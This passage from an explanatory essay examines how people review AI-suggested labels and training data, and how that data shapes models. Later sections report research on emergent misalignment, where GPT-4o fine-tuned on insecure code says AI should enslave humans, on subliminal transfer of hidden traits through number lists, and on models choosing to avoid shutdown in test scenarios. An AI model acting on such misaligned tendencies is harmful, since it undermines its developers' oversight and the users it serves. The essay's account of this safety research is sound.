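A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall, which the abstract calls "dangerous overreliance". But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between these people may explain the result. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. This lowers accuracy only slightly when most suggestions are wrong, as they were here. If 95 per cent of suggestions were correct, the same scepticism could easily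 make a reviewer less accurate than a more trusting one.

The high share of errors also makes 68 per cent less impressive, because someone who rejected all seven suggestions without reading anything would have scored 57 per cent. Since wrong suggestions outnumbered right ones, the experiment did not test whether people stay alert for rare errors, which laboratory studies have found much harder.

How well people did depended heavily on the kind of error:

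| What was wrong with the suggestion | How many people judged it correctly |
| --- | --- |
| A slip in the number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |
| Nothing, but seeing this took specialist knowledge | 21% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. They required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes, not a percentage. The last row is for a table from the technology company BlackBerry. Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either their electricity contracts or the average for the local grid. People who didn't know this mostly rejected a correct value.

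Participants did not slow down for wrong suggestions, spending 54 seconds on them on average and 55 on right ones. Beck and colleagues regret that the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have made on their own.

### Twenty themes, with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include such a group. Its 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose the themes that applied to each. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions about health and vaccination in New York during the pandemic, and 20 possible themes, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

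The control group saw no suggestions. The other three groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a 2023 language model. One group saw a list under the excerpt, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested themes already highlighted among the possible answers.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
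| GPT-4's themes that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, with people's labels as the answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Full agreement with GPT-4 was highest, at 38 per cent, when the interface had already highlighted the model's themes. The F1 score of 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list. A repeat with suggestions from Llama 3.1 gave a smaller overlap, 65 per cent, but almost the same rise in F1, from 0.44 to 0.79.

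F1, the measure from the film-review experiment, here combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also gave) and recall (the share of people's labels that the model also gave). Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to 20 excerpts. People who can't see its labels also assign the theme to 20 excerpts, but only 9 are the same. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.45. Other people, who can see GPT-4's suggestions, also assign the theme to 20 excerpts, and 16 are the same. F1 rises to 0.80, which makes GPT-4 seem much better, although its labels haven't changed.

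People who reviewed suggestions took longer than the control group, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question that only they were asked, about how helpful the suggestions were. They said that they understood the task better and felt more confident, but the groups did not differ significantly on the test questions hidden among the excerpts, which people failed 11.6 per cent of the time overall.

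The suggestions also changed how common one motive appeared to be among New Yorkers. Without suggestions, people found only four excerpts in which somebody based a decision about vaccination on data. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, and the theme went from the rarest personal motive to tied for second most common.

It is hard to say whether those extra 15 labels are errors, because nobody had an independent right answer and people who worked alone often disagreed. With 20 themes to consider, some people may have forgotten one until the list reminded them of it. But GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched those of unassisted people, so the two models may apply the themes in a similar way that most people working alone would not.

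### Not looking, anchoring or not knowing?

A reviewer who misses a wrong label may not have read the record properly, in which case she would have caught the error if made to read it. She may have read it but been anchored by the suggestion, which changed how she saw the record, and would have chosen the right label without it. Or she may lack the knowledge to judge the record, and would have been wrong with or without the suggestion. To distinguish between these causes, researchers need to know what reviewers examined and how similar people label the same records unaided.

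In the emissions experiment, the gap between 82 and 31 per cent suggests that reviewers lacked knowledge. The same people checked both kinds of error, and anyone who skipped the table or deferred to the machine should have missed digit slips about as often as broken rules. Deference cannot explain the BlackBerry table either, because people there rejected the machine's answer. Having to type in a value probably reduced corrections because it took effort. People may have looked less carefully, or they may have noticed an error but lacked the motive to type a correction.

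Anchoring is the more likely explanation for the shift in themes. People who saw suggestions took at least as long as the control group and passed the test questions as often, so most of them evidently read the excerpts. A general lack of knowledge can't explain the shift either, because the control group was comparable and saw no suggestions. But the suggestions may have taught people what a theme meant, or reminded them of it, and the experiment can't separate this from anchoring.

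Photographs allow a similar comparison. Annotators often see an outlined object with a proposed class, such as "car", and confirm or reject it. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), 11 other annotators labelled 1,000 randomly chosen objects from each dataset without a proposal. The objects came in mixed order so that nobody could fall into a habit of saying yes. The difference between the two sets of answers measures how much a proposal biases people towards "yes". The paper attributes this bias partly to lost focus and partly to people's readiness to accept anything that sounds reasonable, so the bias combines inattention with anchoring.

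*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) examines where people look when they correct boxes that a model has drawn around objects. Some reviewers also saw how certain the model was about each box, and they edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than reviewers without this information. This is sensible if the model is usually right when it is certain. Otherwise, reviewers will overlook its most confident mistakes, which active learning also tends to miss.

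Doctors who read scans with AI must accept or override a suggestion, as label reviewers do, although they are not labelling training data. They usually have the knowledge to judge the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports on 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Experience helped somewhat, but even the experts followed many wrong suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the readers' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than in real systems.

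Sánchez also describes a small British eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers typically found 71 per cent unaided but only 39 per cent with the AI, so they clearly had the knowledge to find more than they did with it. Their gaze also changed when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the missing marks affected how they searched the images.

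Expertise gave more protection against the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time both with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so chance may partly explain why the experts' figure did not change.

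People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the wrong advice.

Experts can also err by rejecting correct suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* looked at how doctors diagnose changes in the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 per cent of cases, doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to begin with the right answer and then abandon it, even though the AI agreed with them. Non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis when the AI suggested the right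 one.

### When suggestions do little harm

Several studies found little or no anchoring. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50 per cent longer, so they showed the labels for the next 160 texts. The test was very small, and the annotators did the round with hidden labels second, after seeing how the model labelled such texts.

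In a larger check, reported in *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists corrected a language model's draft labels for 893 pathology reports, covering details such as the type and stage of a cancer. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions. Of 93 comparisons by person, organ and type of detail, 72 showed no change.

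Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists. This is plausible because a pathology report usually states the answer, so a specialist can compare it with the draft. Reviewers of the themes in the New York conversations had no such answer to check against. But the pathologists also co-wrote the paper and had an unusual interest in getting the labels right. Steady average agreement also does not rule out particular errors that both pathologists accepted.

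Suggestions may also affect one part of a label but not another. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in surveillance-style videos and label each one normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds and made people more consistent with one another, but hardly changed the variety of labels. People seem to have used the suggestions mainly to decide where an event started and ended. Gutiérrez and colleagues call this a pilot and do not rule out subtler anchoring.

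Unaided people make many errors too. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what each of more than 10,000 sentences revealed about the speaker, such as sex or diet. The labels they gave were nearly always right, but for most attributes they found only around half of the cases. For instance, they missed that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" may well be a vegetarian. A language model caught several of the cases they missed. These figures come from sentences on which the people and the model disagreed, so they exaggerate how much people miss overall.

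*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a similar result for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Trained annotators labelled a set of hard images, then reconsidered their labels wherever GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, had disagreed. They kept their own label in about half of these cases and adopted the model's answer or combined it with theirs in the rest. Because they had chosen their labels before seeing the model's answer, anchoring is a less likely explanation than in the other experiments.

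### When does review reduce the number of errors?

Suppose that a share e of the suggested labels is wrong. Reviewers accept a share u of the wrong labels, which is undercorrection, and reject a share o of the right ones, which is overcorrection. If they always replace a wrong label with the right one, review removes e(1 − u) and adds (1 − e)o. It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e(1 − u) > (1 − e)o

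If the machine mislabels 10 per cent of the hospital's 100,000 referral letters (e), 10,000 labels are wrong. If reviewers then miss 40 per cent of the wrong labels (u) and change 10 per cent of the right ones (o), they fix 6,000 errors but introduce 9,000 new ones. The review raises the total number of errors from 10,000 to 13,000.

The result depends strongly on how good the suggestions were. The table keeps u and o the same and changes only e.

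| Wrong labels before review | Wrong labels after review |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 13,000 |
| 14,300 | 14,300 |
| 30,000 | 19,000 |

The break-even point is e = o / (1 − u + o), here about 14 per cent. Below it, these reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, so a team that improved a poor model's labels could worsen those of the better model that replaced it. Overcorrection matters because right labels greatly outnumber wrong ones. If the hospital's reviewers rejected 5 per cent of the right labels instead of 10, the total number of wrong labels would fall to 8,500.

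In practice, u and o also change with e. People who rarely see a wrong suggestion will probably reject fewer suggestions of any kind, which lowers o but raises u. The formula also assumes that corrections are right. That is always true when there are only two possible labels, but someone who rightly rejects an emission value of 533 may type in another wrong number. If only a share c of the corrections is right, the left side of the inequality becomes e(1 − u)c.

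Beck and colleagues' figures imply that participants missed about a third of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a third of the right ones. At those rates, review would help only if more than a third of the suggestions were wrong. But most of the mistaken rejections involved the BlackBerry table. Without it, the share of right suggestions rejected falls to roughly 10 per cent, and review would help if more than about one suggestion in eight were wrong. Whether review is worthwhile can therefore depend on a single kind of record that reviewers misunderstand.

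The formula also suggests that requiring people to type in a value could be useful in a dataset with few errors, even though it looks harmful in an experiment with many. In the regression, this requirement left accuracy unchanged over four wrong suggestions and three right ones, because people missed more errors but rejected fewer right suggestions, and the two effects roughly balanced. In the hospital's data, right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one. If the requirement changed people's behavior in the same way there, it would prevent about 12 errors for every extra one it let through.

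### The errors that survive

Whether errors are consistent matters for training, as well as how many there are, because a model can learn a consistent error as a rule. Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that errors in pre-annotated data tend to follow a pattern, while those in purely human work are more random.

This can even reverse the conclusion about the hospital's review. Suppose that all 10,000 wrong labels are on letters that mention "no chest pain", which the software has marked as urgent. A model trained on the unreviewed labels would learn to mark such letters as urgent too. After review, 6,000 of these letters have the right label, and the 9,000 new errors are scattered among the other 90,000 letters. There are now more errors in total, but most letters of each kind are labelled correctly, so the model has a good chance of learning the correct rule. If the reviewers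 instead missed 69 per cent of the errors, as people did with the broken emission rules, 6,900 of the 10,000 letters would stay wrong and the model would probably still learn the mistake.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote catches more errors only if each reviewer usually catches them; otherwise it catches fewer. If five people each miss a digit slip 18 per cent of the time, the majority misses it only 4 per cent of the time. But if each misses a broken rule 69 per cent of the time, the majority misses it 82 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the five judge independently, which people who have all seen the same suggestion may not do. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels, warns that a shared bias can make agreement look like strong evidence. In a school example from *Modernizing Ground Truth*, by Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), annotators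 who take "engagement" to mean raising a hand will agree almost perfectly, but all of them will overlook the quiet pupil who is listening closely.

Models pick up such biases from labels. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled rare targets missed too many of them. Neural networks trained on labels statistically adjusted for this bias detected rare targets better on new data. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that errors compound when developers use anchored judgements to train or calibrate a model that then judges other models.

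A test set can't reveal these faults if people reviewed its labels in the same way. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) ran into a related problem in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They had 51 Hungarian secondary school pupils look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an imperfect AI model and once without, four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public collection, and judged by its labels, the AI raised the pupils' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent. But the model had learned from the same collection's labels, so pupils would gain a point for copying an error that the model and the labels shared and lose one for spotting it.

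A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. They considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to label. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent with the AI, which was not statistically significant. A real gain is harder to detect in the smaller set, and the three graders often disagreed, so some of the new labels may be wrong too. Because 21 of the 27 knees had arthritis, a pupil who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8 per cent.

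Chow and colleagues faced the same risk with their pathology reports, because they measured their language model's accuracy, 92 per cent, against labels that had started as a language model's drafts. This figure is credible because the pathologists labelled 196 of the reports without drafts. Without such a check, a model's score can rise even when its answers stay the same, as GPT-4's F1 score did by 0.32 in the study by Schroeder and colleagues.

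Such a test can even favour the worse of two models. Suppose the hospital tests on 1,000 letters, 100 of which have a wrong suggested label that takes medical knowledge to recognise. The reviewers miss 69 of these errors and wrongly reject 9 of the 900 correct labels. A model that repeats the suggestions labels 90 per cent of the letters correctly, but it scores 96 per cent because it matches the reviewed labels on 960 letters. A model that labels every letter correctly matches them on only 922 and scores 92.2 per cent.

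## Does controlling the data control what the model learns?

The last condition of meaningful intervention is that a reviewer's corrections change the model as intended. Catching every wrong label doesn't guarantee this, because what a model learns from a record depends not only on its contents, which the reviewer can read, but also on the other records, the model's starting parameters and how the developers train it.

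Suppose every urgent letter in the hospital's archive describes a dangerous symptom and contains the word "today", while no routine letter does either. A model could learn to look for dangerous symptoms or for the word "today". Both rules give the right answer on every letter, so the labels give no reason to prefer one. A reviewer could read every letter carefully and find nothing to correct, yet the finished model might mark "Please renew his prescription today" as urgent.

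### Insecure code and harmful advice

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment, first reported in February 2025, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

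The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. It also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions and had the original GPT-4o score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent were misaligned, which here means harmful or contrary to what the developers wanted. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

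In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned in the same way. They suspect that the difference comes from the intention the answers seem to imply. A reviewer who checked only the code could not tell which dataset was dangerous, because the code was identical in both.

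In another experiment, the researchers told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of these lists, leaving out the instruction. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The closer a question's format was to the training data, the more often the trained model gave misaligned answers, so a developer who tested it only with ordinary questions could underestimate the problem.

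Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Most of these datasets came at least partly from language models. Training on incorrect text written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the models' answers also tended to be incoherent.

Some follow-up work is encouraging for reviewers. In one study that Betley and colleagues summarise, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of good examples reduced it. If that threshold applied to the original 6,000 examples, a reviewer who replaced 1,600 of them with secure code would have prevented emergent misalignment, but would still have left 4,400 examples that teach the model to write insecure code.

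Predicting the effect is harder than preventing it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to foresee it in a pre-registered survey. The paper also reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution, which may be why training tends to reach it. The model's earlier training matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Two developers could therefore fine-tune different models on the same carefully reviewed records and get different behaviour.

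### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A reviewer could at least notice insecure code, or wonder why 666 appears so often. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the records look entirely innocent. They called it subliminal learning, and later studies have repeated it in much the same way:

1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
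3. Software discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format.
4. A copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, although it has trained only on numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used 10,000 lists for each dataset and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. With a teacher that preferred wolves, they raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 9 to 50 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But they found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to them:

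W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here W₀ is a table of original parameters, B and A are much smaller tables that training adjusts, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The share of wolf answers was 1 per cent at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10 per cent at rank 512. For the animals tested, training all the parameters directly eliminated the effect.

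The effect also depended on the text around the question. The student had trained with a standard instruction that called it Qwen. The share of wolf answers was 50 per cent with that instruction, 20 per cent when the researchers replaced it with one that called the student ChatGPT, and 13 per cent with no instruction.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be too strong, since Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses. Even if the effect is an artefact, it could affect real models, because many commercial services use LoRA. Two replications that both used LoRA also got conflicting results. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained a version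 of the same model on 30,000 lists and got the target animal almost every time.

The student normally has to start from the same parameters as the teacher, or very similar ones. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) sets out a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why. If teacher and student share their starting parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's on average, whatever the outputs are about.

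A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point. On a given input, the outputs of the two models differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply the move by Δ:

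Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers and the difference between the models is about cats. If the models have different starting points, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also does not show whether the trait will be strong enough to notice after realistic training.

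### Could a better inspection find the preference?

Hadley and Gultepe think the link between the teacher's numbers and the animal is mostly accidental. If the link were meaningful, an expert might learn to recognise the pattern. A model that prefers cats might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. But when Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, which should have drowned out a meaningful association, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in the other.

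Other results suggest that meaning plays some part. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, and that transfer among 30 colour preferences falls into clear clusters. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that teachers told to love an animal wrote larger numbers for larger and faster animals. A reviewer could find that pattern with a spreadsheet, but correcting it would not have weakened the transfer. Students acquired the preference just as strongly when Kim and Choi evened out the average size of the numbers.

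Automated inspection has done little better. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to identify the trait from the lists, but the models failed. Hadley and Gultepe examined a model's internal activity as it processed the lists and found no trace of the animal. They found a partial signal in the training gradients, the directions in which the data would push the parameters, but only when they created the teacher's preference by directly altering the teacher's internal activity. When they used a written instruction instead, they found nothing useful in the gradients. They also knew which animals to look for, whereas a developer inspecting unfamiliar data would not.

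Kim and Choi tried banning whatever output carried a teacher model's trait. They tested two small models, 16 traits and six formats, such as numbers and computer code. When they banned the character that a teacher overused most, a new overused character appeared in 102 of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format. When they banned all digits, a teacher with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" instead, and when they banned that word, it wrote misspellings.

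They present this as evidence that bans move a trait without removing it. But their widest ban cut the preference that students acquired by three quarters. Their recommended alternative, replacing the activity of the few components that put the trait into the teacher's text, only halved it. Banning particular tokens therefore seems worthwhile, even though the text still differs from what a neutral model would write.

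### Removing a topic from the training data

People have much more control over what a model knows, provided they can act before it learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for biological knowledge that might help somebody make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the relevant documents and some without.

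The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. A milder version ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

The standard four-option test could hide a model's ignorance, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second test that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

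The effect also lasted longer than that of earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. Even when fine-tuned on relevant text, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that that much training would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part, since the test and dataset they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Although their filtered models lacked the relevant facts, they could also answer questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt.

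Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge more precisely by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about hydroponic farming, for example, might lose only a phrase about food poisoning. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

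Rathi and Radford found that filtering can work well even with a poor classifier, if the developers set it to remove more text and train for long enough. However, a classifier that detects medical knowledge can miss text that contributes to a medical capability without containing that knowledge. A small amount of relevant text can also be enough for a model to learn a capability. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

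Filtering out a broad category of data can also weaken a model mainly on a small part of that category. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. But in the largest model, with three billion parameters, one family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss in sequence prediction. Predictions about mutations hardly changed for some other families. Fine-tuning the largest model on viral proteins, which cost $47 to $79, restored its sequence predictions.

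Developers can combine filtering with training that actively suppresses a subject. *DETER* (2026) reports that in a small model this made medical knowledge harder to restore and reduced general performance less than suppression alone did. Only a quarter of the documents worth filtering out were the most useful ones for suppression, so the two methods work best with different selections from the same data.

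### Changing how a model tends to behave

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A fact may appear in only a few documents, but a model can learn rudeness almost anywhere in its training data. They point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it.

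In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They again trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. One training set left out most discussion of AI, which meant removing about 9 per cent of the text. Two others included about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in one set and badly in the other. The researchers then described situations to the models, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and asked them to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. They had written synthetic documents to match only some of these questions.

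| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A reviewer who can only delete records therefore lacks the more effective option. The results come from choices between two written answers, so they are limited evidence of what a model would do when it could actually take actions.

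All four models then went through the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. The model with good examples still did best, choosing the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time when the researchers also instructed it to behave well, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with added bad examples, which had done worse than the ordinary-text model before this training, now did better than it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. Somebody who judged the bad examples by reading them, or even by testing the model between the two stages, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their effect on the final model.

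### Tracing an output back to the data

Instead of predicting what a record will do, developers can start from the model's behaviour and look for the records responsible. Methods for this are known as data attribution. The most direct is to remove a record, train the model again and compare the outputs, but nobody can do this for billions of records. Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining:

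change in error on t if z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the training record, t is the output to explain and n is the number of training records. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how the error on z would change with each parameter, and ∇ℓ(t) does the same for t. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average error over the dataset curves as the parameters change. The formula includes H because a single record can easily shift a parameter that the rest of the data barely constrains. A positive result means that removing z would increase the error on t.

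The calculation is easy for a model with one parameter. Suppose the hospital predicts the same waiting time for every patient, the average of 100 past waits, which is 10 days. One of the records says 60 days. A new patient waits 8 days. If the error is half the squared difference, each gradient is the prediction minus the actual wait, and H is 1. The gradients are 10 − 8 = 2 for the new patient and 10 − 60 = −50 for the suspicious record. The formula gives

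(1/100) · 2 · (−50) = −1

so removing the record should reduce the error on the new patient by 1. Actual retraining lowers the average to about 9.5 days and reduces the error from 2 to 1.12, a fall of 0.88. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats the removal as a very small change, and this record was an extreme one.

In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each gradient has 6.9 billion entries, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. H would have 48 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average error, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Some versions need fewer resources, but the paper argues that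 the gradients still take too much storage and computation.

Developers now have more tools for attribution, including software libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) for large language models. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train the model towards a given output, and separately away from it, then check which training examples' errors change the most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, but describe finding the most influential data as "a fundamental open problem".

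Checking an attribution is also expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of time on high-end graphics chips to train each of their models. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining such a model once without the suspected records would cost about $80,000. Even then, the effect of a single record would be so small that random differences between training runs could hide it.

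Training data attribution methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. For example, a company accused of training on unsuitable material might publish only the analysis that found the material had no influence.

Even an accurate score needs interpretation. Each of the hospital's 960 uncorrected letters from the mislabelled clinic would have a tiny influence, so a reviewer who looked only at the ten highest-scoring records might never notice what the letters have in common. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples with the most influence on a model's past need not be the best ones to train on next, and argues that attribution is especially valuable for explaining why. Subliminal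 learning makes such explanations difficult. As Hadley and Gultepe observe, someone who correctly traced a love of owls to a set of number lists would still not understand how the lists had caused it.

### What perfect attention could achieve

A reviewer who could read every record, never got tired and knew the subject thoroughly would reject the 6,000 pieces of insecure code. That would prevent the wider misalignment even if she didn't foresee it. She could also keep a body of knowledge out of a model very effectively, at least until someone fine-tuned it. Reading every record would be valuable because a small number of bad documents can affect a model trained on a very large dataset.

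She would approve the number lists, however, and she would be right by any standard that applies to a list of numbers. To reject them, she would need to know that they came from a model with an unwanted trait and that the new model had the same starting parameters. Someone who knew both facts could make a better decision than she could, even without reading the lists. Tests with seeded errors would not expose this weakness, because they measure whether reviewers catch faults that are visible in the records.

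She also couldn't tell from the hospital's letters whether the model would learn to recognise dangerous symptoms or the word "today". She could settle this by adding routine letters that contain "today" and urgent ones that don't, but she would first have to suspect that the word was a problem. She would be much more likely to suspect it after seeing a trained model put a repeat prescription at the front of the queue.

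## Which cockpit and factory findings fail to transfer to model development?

Findings about urgency mostly fail to transfer from cockpits and factories to model development, while findings about attention mostly hold. A pilot may have seconds to take over from a failing autopilot. Someone who reviews training data usually has days, but she may never learn that she missed something. Unlike a pilot, she also supervises a system's development rather than its operation, and her corrections become part of that system.

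Each judgment below depends on whether model development meets the condition under which the finding holds. Most of these judgments are inferences, because few researchers have tested the findings on people who build models. The table also covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files.

| Finding | Condition behind it | Does model development meet it? | Verdict |
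| --- | --- | --- | --- |
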